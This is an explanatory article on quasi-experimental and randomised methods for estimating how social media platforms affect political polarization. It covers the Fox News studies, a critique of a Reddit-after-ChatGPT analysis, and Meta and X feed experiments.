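# Natural experiments and quasi-experimental methods for estimating how social media platforms affect political polarization

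## Why comparing users with non-users does not measure a platform's effect

Political polarization is the division of a public into opposed camps. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters relative to one's own side, while ideological polarization is the distance between groups in their policy views or self-described ideology. A country can have one without much of the other, since supporters of opposing parties may agree about taxes and schools and still dislike each other. Survey researchers often measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50 points.

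Many people suspect that social media platforms such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok widen these divisions, usually through the companies' choices about feed ranking, moderation and interface design. In feed ranking, an algorithm selects and orders the posts a user sees. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Moderation means removing, labelling or restricting posts and accounts under a company's rules. Interface design covers how the product presents posts and lets people respond to them, through features such as share buttons, like counts and default settings.

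Surveys that ask people how much they use a platform often find that heavy users are more polarized than everyone else, but this difference could appear even if the platform had no effect on polarization.

### Who uses platforms, and what they do there

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) analysed the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey of US citizens. People with a larger gap between their thermometer ratings of Republicans and Democrats posted about politics more often, on both Facebook and Twitter/X, in both 2020 and 2024. Posting may polarize people, or people who already dislike the other party may have more to say. Törnberg describes the pattern without making a causal claim.

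An invented example shows how much the second explanation could account for. Suppose a platform changes nobody's feelings, but strong partisans enjoy using it more than weak partisans do. Strong partisans have a thermometer gap of 60 points with or without the platform, and weak partisans have a gap of 40.

| | Thermometer gap, with or without the platform | Heavy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
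| Strong partisans | 60 | 75 people | 25 people |
| Weak partisans | 40 | 25 people | 75 people |
| Average gap of the group | | 55 | 45 |

Heavy users of a platform could be 10 points more polarized than other people even if the platform had no effect on them. Selection could produce the whole gap if the people who chose to use the platform were already more polarized.

Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Törnberg found that the partisan balance of posting on Twitter/X swung by about 50 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, from heavily Democratic to modestly Republican. Comparing posters with non-posters in 2020 and again in 2024 therefore involves rather different sets of people, and the result could change even if nobody changed their mind.

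The standard correction is to compare users with similar non-users. In *The Hostile Audience*, a study of broadband access, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2015) were concerned that household income and political interest may be correlated with both internet use and partisan hostility. Researchers can measure these two with a survey, but other differences are harder to measure. In *The Behavioral, Economic, and Political Impact of the Internet and Social Media*, Sabatini (2023) points to personality traits that no survey recorded and to local conditions. Richer areas attract broadband investment, and their wealth also changes politics in ways that researchers could easily attribute to the internet.

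*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) shows how large the error can be by comparing observational estimates with the results of a very large randomised experiment on Facebook. The study measured how information spreads between users, not polarization. The unadjusted estimates overstated the effect of peers by 320%. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics removed little of the bias. Adjusting for earlier behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91% of it, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%. Adjustment can therefore work, at least for this outcome, but it did so here with detailed records of past behaviour, and an outside researcher with a survey mostly has demographics.

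Polarization may also affect how people use social media, which is called reverse causation. A person who has grown angry at the other party may open the app more often and look for posts that share the anger. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can help test for this. *Affective polarization in the digital age* (Nordbrandt, 2021) used Dutch panel data and found that affective polarization predicted later social media use, with no support for the reverse. *The Way We Use Social Media Matters* (Matthes, Nanz and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite in Austria, using two survey waves before the 2019 national election. People who shared, posted or commented on politics more in the first wave were more polarized in the second, by about 1.5 points for each step on a seven-point frequency scale, after adjustment for earlier polarization and other traits. Only reading about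 politics on social media made no detectable difference, and polarization did not predict later use.

The Austrian analysis covers 406 people surveyed twice, less than two months apart, so the two results may disagree because they differ in country, timing or the kind of use. Neither result establishes causation. A panel shows which variable a researcher measured first, but a third factor can still affect both. For example, a campaign scandal might prompt someone to post in August and leave them more hostile by September. Matthes and colleagues say that two waves cannot rule out reverse causality.

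Feed ranking adds a complication that newspapers and television largely lacked. Suppose a user pauses on an angry post about the other party. A ranking system trained on such signals predicts that the user will respond to similar posts and places more of them near the top of the feed. The user then sees and responds to more of them, which gives the system more data for the next round of ranking. After a year the feed reflects both the user's taste and the company's algorithm, and a record of what the user saw is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that such loops also make results depend on when researchers measure the effect, since it may be different after two weeks than after two years.

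The feedback loop between users' clicks and the algorithm's ranking also makes statistical adjustment less reliable. If earlier ranking shaped a user's past clicks, then controlling for those clicks may remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Separating the user's influence from the algorithm's requires methods designed for that purpose.

### The comparison nobody can observe

The researcher wants to know how polarized the same person would have been without the platform. This alternative is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it for a person or a country. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that we will never know how politics would have gone without Facebook or Twitter.

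In the usual notation, *Y*(1) is a person's thermometer gap with the platform and *Y*(0) is the same person's gap without it. The average effect is the mean of the difference between the two, across everyone in the population of interest:

average effect = average of [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

Only one of the two values ever occurs for each person, so the survey comparison takes *Y*(1) from users and *Y*(0) from non-users. The resulting difference equals the platform's average effect on its users plus the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if the users had not used the platform. In the table, the effect is 0 and the gap is 10.

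Randomisation removes the second part. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 200 people in the table used the platform, about 50 strong and 50 weak partisans would land in each group, both groups would average about 50 points, and the difference would be close to the true value of zero. Randomisation would also roughly balance income, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Chance can still leave small groups unbalanced, but the imbalance has no systematic direction and shrinks as the groups grow.

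### What takes the place of the coin

Researchers can seldom randomly assign who is exposed to a platform's decisions. They look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that exposes some people and not others in a way close to random. A quasi-experimental design estimates a causal effect without random assignment by the researcher, under stated assumptions.

Titiunik (2020) complains in *Natural Experiments* that writers use the term "natural experiment" in very different ways. Some reserve it for lotteries run by someone other than the researcher. In Texas, for example, state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl after redistricting to decide who would serve two years and who would serve four. Most writers also include cases without a lottery. In Copenhagen, officials chose four of fifteen districts to try out local administration because those four resembled the city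 as a whole. That may have produced a fair comparison, but no one can state the probability that a given district would be chosen.

Titiunik argues that this is a difference in kind, and that calling the Copenhagen case "almost" an experiment hides it. Nearly every event that researchers use to study platforms is of the Copenhagen type, so they have to argue that the groups are comparable, with evidence about how the exposure came about. According to *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (2020), whatever determined exposure must be strongly related to it, must not result from the outcome, and must be independent of the outcome's other causes. No test can fully confirm the last condition. Titiunik stresses that an outside event still has an advantage over an ordinary survey comparison, because researchers can check whether the groups already differed before it happened.

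Five designs do most of the work:

- In difference-in-differences, the researcher compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one, assuming that both would have changed equally had there been no exposure (parallel trends).
- An instrument is a variable that shifts platform use or exposure and affects the outcome in no other way, which lets the researcher use only the part of people's exposure that the variable explains.
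- In an interrupted time series, the researcher compares an outcome after a dated change with a forecast from its earlier course.
- A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unexposed units, such as other countries, built to match the exposed unit before the change and to stand in for it afterwards.
- In a regression discontinuity, the researcher compares people or places just on either side of a cutoff that decides exposure, such as a boundary between two service areas.

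### The television studies

Social media researchers took much of this approach from work on television, which had the same selection problem. In a survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5% of the audience of Fox News, a conservative US cable channel, called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) point out in *The Fox News Effect* that Republicans may have been more likely to choose the channel, or that watching it may have led people to become Republicans.

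DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns where Fox News was available on cable with towns where it was not, rather than comparing viewers with non-viewers. Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to negotiate with local cable companies one at a time, so by November 2000 some towns had it and their neighbours did not. The study used voting results from 9,256 towns in 28 states. Its outcome was the Republican share of the presidential vote, which is not a measure of polarization.

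Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 5.9 percentage points in towns with Fox News and by 7.1 points in towns without it. Those figures alone would wrongly suggest that the conservative channel reduced the Republican vote. The towns with Fox News were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried 44.5 channels on average, compared with 24.7 elsewhere. When DellaVigna and Kaplan weighted towns by votes cast, adjusted for demographics and the cable system, and compared towns within the same congressional district or county, they estimated that Fox News increased the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

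The second number is more believable than the first because, among towns in the same district with similar cable systems, a town's 1996 vote no longer predicted whether it had Fox News. Placebo tests for years when the channel did not exist also found no effect, either between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. These are good checks, but an earlier draft of the study, with fewer states, unweighted towns and noisier data, had found no effect. The data also had a flaw that came out ten years later. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places counted as lacking Fox News in 2000 did have it. With better data, the estimate kept the same direction but fell by roughly half, to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

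By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could not use differences in availability to study later elections. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used the channel's number in the local lineup. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, so the position depended heavily on when a company upgraded its equipment and signed its contracts. Lowering Fox News's channel number by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. That extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among people who watched because of the channel's position. This is a complier effect, an average over only the people whose exposure the instrument (here, channel position) changed, and it may not hold for devoted viewers who would find the channel at any number.

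One concern with this instrument is that cable companies may have given Fox News low channel numbers where people already liked it. Satellite subscribers provide a test because they see the same national lineup whatever the local cable company does. If the areas with low numbers were already more conservative, satellite subscribers there should also have watched more Fox News, but they did not.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu stressed that channel position is only an instrument for estimating the effect of viewing, and that the channel's full effect is much larger than the effect of its number. Estimating the full effect required a model in which viewers prefer news close to their own views, the news shifts those views, and the shifted views strengthen the preference. According to the model, cable news increased ideological polarization by about as much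 as a national survey had recorded over the decade, a fairly small rise in absolute terms. The model's estimates of the Republican gain from Fox News are 0.46 points in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. The 2008 figure extrapolates from a few minutes of viewing a week to a whole audience, so I would rely on it much less than on the 0.3-point estimate.

Natural experiments are harder to find for social media. Platforms mostly spread after broadband had reached nearly everyone, Sabatini notes, and anybody anywhere could sign up, so there is seldom an equivalent of the town whose cable company had not yet struck a deal. Researchers have had to use other chance differences, such as where a platform's first users happened to live. They also rarely know what individuals did online, or whether they logged in at all. Many studies therefore count everyone with potential access as exposed and estimate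 the average effect of having access, across a group that includes both constant users and people who never used the platform.

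## Deciding which effect to estimate and how to measure polarization

Researchers might want to estimate several effects besides that of having access to a platform. A government deciding whether to restrict feed ranking, for example, needs to know how ranking affects people who already use a platform, which a study of access does not measure. Researchers therefore have to choose the target effect, or estimand, before they choose a design. The estimand specifies which change they are studying, for whom, over what period and on which outcome. *What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) recommends stating it in terms that exist outside any statistical model. A researcher could ask how much smaller the average thermometer gap of adult US Facebook users would be after three months with a chronological feed, instead of asking for "the coefficient on broadband access", which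 only has a meaning inside a model.

### Which change

Most studies of platforms aim at one of five changes, and each needs a different kind of variation.

| Target effect | Situations to compare | Variation that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Having internet access | The same area with and without fast internet | Differences in the cost or timing of building networks |
| Having a platform | The same people with and without the platform | Staggered arrival, a ban, an outage, or accidents in where the first users lived |
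| Being shown a ranked feed | Ranked and chronological feeds on the same platform | The date when a company introduces ranking, or a group of users whom it leaves on the old feed |
| Being subject to a moderation rule | The same platform with and without the rule | A dated rule change, or a law that applies in only some countries |
| Seeing a design feature | The same posts with and without, for example, a share button | A feature that some users, devices or countries receive first |

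A broad change includes narrower ones. A household that gets broadband gains access to Facebook, including its ranking, moderation and share button, but also to email, news sites and online shopping. An estimate of the effect of broadband combines the effects of all of these.

Lelkes and colleagues found that broadband access increased partisan hostility in the United States, which they measured through feelings about presidential candidates. Twitter's feed algorithm cannot explain any of this result, because their latest survey dates from 2008 and Twitter introduced the algorithm in 2016, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Lelkes and colleagues proposed that broadband increased hostility because people who had it visited websites that leaned towards their own party more often than people with slow dial-up connections did. A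 ban on feed ranking would not have removed those websites.

Showing users a ranked feed can change both the order of posts and which posts they see. When Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in 2023, the algorithmic feed reordered posts and also added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Comparing it with the chronological feed gives the combined effect of both changes. To estimate the effect of order alone, a researcher would need a case in which the company reordered posts without adding any.

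### For whom, for how long, and on or off

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could estimate the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Switching it on for people who had used the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (s.d., a unit of spread used to compare effects measured on different scales). Switching it off for people who had used the algorithmic feed made no detectable difference.

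It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the effect of introducing an algorithm by reversing the sign of the effect of removing it. One possible reason the effects differ is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed afterwards. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference between the effects, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Strictly, the 0.12 estimate applies only to the minority who had opted out of the default.

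How long the change lasts matters for similar reasons. An afternoon-long platform outage can show the effect of missing an afternoon of posts, but people who lose a platform for a year may find other sources of news. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, kept alternative ranking algorithms running for up to six months on Facebook, Reddit and X, partly because users seem to take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Their software worked only in desktop browsers, so their estimates describe the effect of changing part of each person's social media use while everyone else's feed stayed the same.

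### Survey measures of polarization

Researchers divide a change in the thermometer gap by the standard deviation of the gap across respondents so that they can compare it with results on other scales. Suppose a respondent rates their own party at 75 and the other party at 25, and a change to the feed reduces the gap from 50 to 48. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the effect is 2 ÷ 30, or about 0.07 s.d. In a more varied sample with a standard deviation of 40 points, the same 2-point change would be 0.05 s.d. A reader needs the effect in both points and standard deviations, because the standardized effect depends on who answered the survey.

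Another way to judge the size of the effect is to compare it with the trend. Stray and colleagues put the average rise in the US gap at about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so a 2-point fall would undo a little over three years of it. The same effect sounds much smaller when reported as 0.07 s.d.

A change in the gap between a respondent's ratings of the two parties does not show which rating changed. The gap falls from 50 to 48 if the respondent warms to the other party by 2 points or cools towards their own by 2 points. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the gap fell by 1.5 points because ratings of the other party rose and ratings of the respondents' own party fell. Someone who comes to despise both parties equally has a gap of zero, which few people would call a healthy outcome. Respondents also use the scale differently and picture different people, since "Republicans"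 may bring to mind a senator for one respondent and a neighbour for another.

Social-distance questions are meant to be closer to everyday life. Respondents say, for instance, how comfortable they would be with a friend or a son-in-law who supports the other party. The situations are hypothetical, though, and people may give the tolerant answer because it sounds better. If most respondents already say they are comfortable, the answers have little room to improve. Stray and colleagues combined a friendship question with thermometer ratings in a single index, which fell by 0.027 s.d. Their 1.5-point thermometer result is on a different scale, so dividing it by 0.027 does not give the standard deviation of the thermometer gap.

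For ideological polarization, surveys often ask people to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. The labels mean different things to different people, and someone can call themselves more conservative without changing their view on any policy. Researchers also have to look at the distance between groups, not only the overall average. If Democrats average 3 and Republicans 5 on a seven-point scale, and both groups move half a point to the right, the overall average becomes more conservative but the distance between the parties is still 2.

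The conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues found in answers to policy questions is evidence of persuasion. It would also be polarization if only people on the right moved. Democrats' views were largely unaffected, which suggests this happened, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. A study that measured only thermometer ratings would have found no political effect of X's algorithm.

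### Votes and text

Vote shares have some advantages over surveys because they record what people did, exist for every district, and go back decades. But they are a poor measure of polarization. If one party's share rises from 50% to 51%, its supporters may have moved further from the other side, a few moderates may have changed their vote, or some of the other party's supporters may have stayed home.

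Researchers who have no survey from the right place and time often analyze what people wrote instead. They can count phrases, or use a language model to score each post for ideology, hostility or toxicity. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians, Journalists, and a Sample of Partisan Users on Twitter and Reddit* (2023) used a trained classifier to score the feelings expressed in posts that mentioned any of 215 political entities. Such methods can process millions of posts from years ago, but a model may misclassify sarcasm or attribute a quoted view to the writer. Toxicity scores also usually don't account for the target, so an insult to one's own party counts as much as an insult to the other party. Text data also leaves out people who read without posting.

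### Changes in who posts and changes of mind

The average post can become more extreme even if nobody changes their mind. A forum might have ten moderates, whose posts all score 1 for extremity, and ten strong partisans, whose posts all score 3. If each person writes ten posts a month, the average score is 2. If an election campaign then discourages the moderates from posting and they write only five each, the average rises to 2.33.

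In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) analysed 5.1 billion comments on Reddit, which is divided into thousands of topic forums called subreddits. They scored each political comment by the partisan leaning of its subreddit, ignoring the comment's wording, and inferred that leaning from the other subreddits its commenters used. The comments' average distance from the centre stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 standard deviations from 2012 to the end of 2015, then reached 1.86 by November 2016.

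People who first commented on politics in 2016 wrote 38% of that year's political comments. If they had been only as polarized as the average in 2015, polarization would have risen less than half as much in 2016. Existing users also moved, all at the same time, but when the same people were compared twelve months apart, at most 11.3% had moved a full standard deviation towards the extremes. Before 2016 the figure was about 2% to 3%.

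The same problem can make a moderation policy look more successful than it was. According to *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen*, hostility among right-leaning Reddit users peaked between 2016 and 2020, mainly because of newcomers to r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Hostility fell after Reddit banned the forum in 2020, but the users may have moved to another site and stayed hostile there.

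Following the same authors over time removes much of this problem, because each author's later comments are compared with their earlier ones. But it leaves out people who quit, and it cannot distinguish a change of mind from a change in what someone chooses to write about.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines how comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release was unrelated to any platform's decisions, but the study still required choosing which effect to estimate and how to measure polarization. It also lacked an unexposed group, a common difficulty in platform research, because everyone gained access to ChatGPT on the same day.

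Wang and colleagues measured how comments posted from September 2022 to the end of February 2023 changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November. They then subtracted the change across the same date a year earlier, which makes the study a difference-in-differences with 2021–22 as the unexposed group. The data covered 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors. To exclude anyone who joined after ChatGPT's release, the study included only authors who had commented at least once between June and the start of December 2021.

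Their ideological measure counts phrases that one party used more than the other in the 2021 record of speeches in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. They gave each comment a slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and labelled commenters as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their average slant from June to the start of December 2021. For affective polarization, they measured tone with a hostility score, based on how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", and a toxicity score from a language model.

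The two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions. Relative to the year before, liberal-leaning authors' comments became more liberal by 0.0030 and conservative-leaning authors' comments became more conservative by 0.0026, while hostility and toxicity fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological shift to chatbots' tendency to agree with the text users give them. They found that replies a detector rated as machine-like leaned towards the position of the post they answered. They argue that because most political discussion takes place among people who agree, such replies would strengthen existing views.

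They describe the ideological shift as substantial because it would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but it is less than 0.1 standard deviations. The descriptions differ so much because at least half of all comments have a slant of exactly 0, so a tiny shift moves a comment past many others. Hostility fell by 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations and toxicity by less than 0.01.

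Wang and colleagues also warn that their results concern the content on the forum, and that text alone cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed. If polite partisans used ChatGPT to write more comments while rude ones did not, average toxicity would fall even though nobody had become more polite. To address this, they compared authors with themselves and gave each author equal weight on each day, and the results held up. These checks deal reasonably well with changes in who posts, but the comparison year is a bigger problem.

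### Whether 2021 is a fair comparison for 2022

The design assumes that, without ChatGPT, comments would have changed after November 2022 as they did after November 2021. Adding up the published estimates gives each year's change separately.

| Change after 30 November | 2021–22 (comparison) | 2022–23 (ChatGPT) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
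| Slant, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Hostility, liberal-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |

Slant hardly changed in the winter when ChatGPT appeared. Almost all of the ideological effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups seemed to move towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a deviation from the earlier year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence, but they say in their title and abstract that language models polarize.

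The method of labelling authors probably explains the earlier movement. Someone with no particular leaning who happened to mention gas prices twice in October 2021 would count as conservative-leaning. Those two comments also fall in the comparison year's "before" period, so when the person goes back to writing as usual in December, they seem to have become more moderate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It does not affect the ChatGPT year in the same way, because both its "before" and "after" periods came long after the comments used to assign the labels.

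If this explanation is right, the effect should be largest among people who comment rarely, since a few stray phrases can decide their label. The study's results fit this, as the effect was about four times as large among less active commenters. Wang and colleagues take that as a sign that occasional commenters relied more on ChatGPT. But the slant of those commenters barely changed in 2022–23 itself.

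The placebo tests are more informative. When Wang and colleagues reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released a year earlier, they got effects of +0.0033 and −0.0030, almost a mirror image of the main result. They concluded that there was no earlier polarizing trend. But a placebo test should give roughly zero, and this one shows that 2021–22 also differed from 2020–21, when slant hardly moved. An ordinary seasonal pattern would have appeared in all three winters.

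They also tried a false release date of 30 May 2022, with 30 May 2021 as the comparison. This time both groups seemed to become more partisan in the comparison year, by 0.0033 and 0.0018. The period used to assign the labels began on 1 June 2021, so authors looked more partisan once it started and less partisan once it ended, as regression to the mean would predict.

The slant score is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven other models that score political leaning, and none explained even 0.1% of its variation. Phrases such as "gas prices" and "nursing homes" may reflect the topic of a comment more than the writer's political side.

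The proposed mechanism also requires far more machine-written text than other studies have found. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, estimated that such text made up at most 1.28% of r/politics comments in any month from 2022 to 2024. They counted only long comments and used a strict threshold, so the true share may be higher. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found only a small increase in machine-written text across Reddit after ChatGPT's release. Even if chatbots had helped with 5% of comments, each of those comments would have had to shift by 0.06, or 1.7 s.d., to move the average by 0.003.

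Wang and colleagues instead classified the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as machine-assisted. The detector gave the median comment only a 16.5% chance of being written by a human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT.

The fall in hostility is better supported, because it took place in 2022–23 and hostility was flat in the comparison year. But 2021 is a weak comparison for another reason. The United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022, so the "before" period includes the end of a national campaign, while the autumn of 2021 had no such campaign. Hostility may have fallen simply because people calmed down after the election. The placebo tests that Wang and colleagues report for the election date don't rule this out, because they concern slant.

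The fall in hostility is also not clearly a decline in affective polarization. Conservative-leaning authors became less hostile by 0.0058 when replying to other conservatives and by 0.0055 when replying to liberals, so the difference in their hostility toward the two groups barely changed.

Labelling authors from comments written before September 2021 would remove the overlap with the comparison year, but not the influence of the election. To account for the election, researchers could compare communities within the same months, as *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did with 149 subreddits. It found no faster rise in machine-like comments in forums where people look for information than in other forums. A study of polarization would need political forums whose members followed the same election but differed in how readily they took up ChatGPT.

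## What randomised experiments have found, and why there are few of them

Researchers have run only about a dozen large randomised experiments on social media platforms. Where they found any effect on affective polarization, it was small, usually about 0.03 standard deviations or 1 to 2 points on the feeling thermometer. Each experiment changed only some users' experience of a platform, so a platform could have larger effects on society as a whole.

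### Offering people news from the other side

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) changed what people saw on Facebook without the company's help. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American adults recruited through Facebook ads completed a survey. Near the end, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and another third saw buttons for four conservative outlets, such as Fox News. The rest saw no buttons. About half of the people who saw buttons subscribed to at least one outlet. Nobody was paid to subscribe, and Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts subscribers saw.

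About two months later, 17,635 people answered Levy's second survey. Those who had been offered outlets from the opposing side scored 0.03 s.d. lower on an index of affective polarization than those who had been offered outlets from their own side, and their thermometer gap was 0.58 points smaller. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated reductions were 0.06 s.d. and 0.96 points. Opinions on political issues and figures didn't detectably change.

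This difference could mean that opposing news made people less hostile or that friendly news made them more hostile. Comparisons with the control group suggest that opposing news reduced hostility, but people in the control group were more likely to return for the second survey, and Levy advises caution about those comparisons.

Levy also found that Facebook showed subscribers fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, and concluded that the algorithm may increase polarization. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment randomised only the subscription offers, so it did not measure the algorithm's effect.

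### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on its live feeds during the 2020 US presidential election. Three of them changed the feed for about three months:

- Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one, in a study of more than 20,000 users on each platform.
- In a study of about 23,000 Facebook users, the same team removed reshared posts.
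- Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also among about 23,000 Facebook users.

The experiments changed what people saw. For example, the feed with fewer like-minded sources contained less uncivil language and more posts from the other political side than the ordinary Facebook feed, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. But none of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes.

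Researchers on the project published another experiment in July 2026. They removed sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods, and users' beliefs did not measurably change, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Most users had seen little from such sources beforehand, so the removal could change little for them.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested what happens when people leave a platform. Their main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would experience the study similarly. The estimates therefore cover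 the five weeks when only the first group was away.

On a typical day in those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the deactivation group still used the platform, compared with almost 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this, so their estimates are complier effects.

Allcott and colleagues found that deactivating Facebook reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.031 s.d., and deactivating Instagram reduced it by 0.030 s.d. They describe both effects as close to zero and not statistically significant. The Facebook estimate was significant at the usual 5% level on its own (*P* = 0.049), but not after they corrected for the greater chance of a false positive when several outcomes are tested. They also ruled out effects on issue polarization, a form of ideological polarization, larger than 0.04 s.d. in either direction. The clearest effect was on political participation, mainly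 online, which fell by 0.167 s.d. among Facebook users.

An earlier and much smaller experiment, run before the 2018 midterm elections, found that deactivating Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest the 2020 result may have differed because people hear so much about politics from other sources during a presidential campaign. Facebook users replaced about a quarter of the lost time with other social media and news apps. The estimate therefore measures the effect of replacing Facebook with whatever people chose to do instead.

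### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In the chronological-feed experiment, the control group kept Facebook's normal feed, but Meta changed that feed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

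Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to measure how often users viewed links to different news outlets. They found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference, which readers could otherwise take as evidence that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

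Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't show how much. Guess and colleagues classified a post as untrustworthy if its user had at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor factual ratings. The drop began on 3 November, so it overlapped with only about the last seven weeks of a thirteen-week experiment. The 24% also comes from a before-and-after comparison without an unexposed group, and the end of the campaign may have changed what people read.

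Guess and colleagues replied in a letter published with the critique, as Courthouse News reported. Their original article had acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system.

The random assignment still makes the comparison fair, because both groups lived through the same weeks. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranking system that Meta had temporarily changed to reduce misinformation. If the ordinary ranking is more polarizing than the temporary version, the experiment may have underestimated the benefit of switching to a chronological feed. Outsiders can't check this because Meta has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the changes. The deactivation experiment is less likely to have this problem, since participants got their accounts back on 4 November.

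### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their 2023 experiment without the company's permission. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

People who switched to the algorithm gave more conservative answers to several questions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

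The main analysis measured affective polarization with an index that also included party identification. The estimated effect on this index was −0.004 s.d. for switching the algorithm on and 0.002 s.d. for switching it off. The published *P*-values imply a margin of error of about 0.03 s.d. for each estimate. The experiment therefore rules out large effects, but switching the algorithm on could still have increased the index by about 0.03 s.d.

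The experiment detected an effect on political attitudes from only one of the two switches. That alone does not show that the two effects differ, because an experiment can miss a real effect in a group that is too small. But the group with no detectable effect was the larger one, with 3,759 people compared with 1,206.

The difference can also be tested directly. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the two effects would add up to zero. Gauthier and colleagues list a test of this kind in their supplement, and the main results allow a rough version. On the overall index of political attitudes, the effects were 0.124 s.d. and 0.017 s.d., both in the conservative direction, which add up to 0.141 s.d. The published *P*-values imply that this sum has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.05. If the true sum were zero, a result this far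 from zero would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

The evidence is weaker for some individual questions. On the Trump investigations, the two effects were +5.5 and −1.0 percentage points. Their sum, 4.5 points, has a standard error of about 2.7 and could easily be due to chance.

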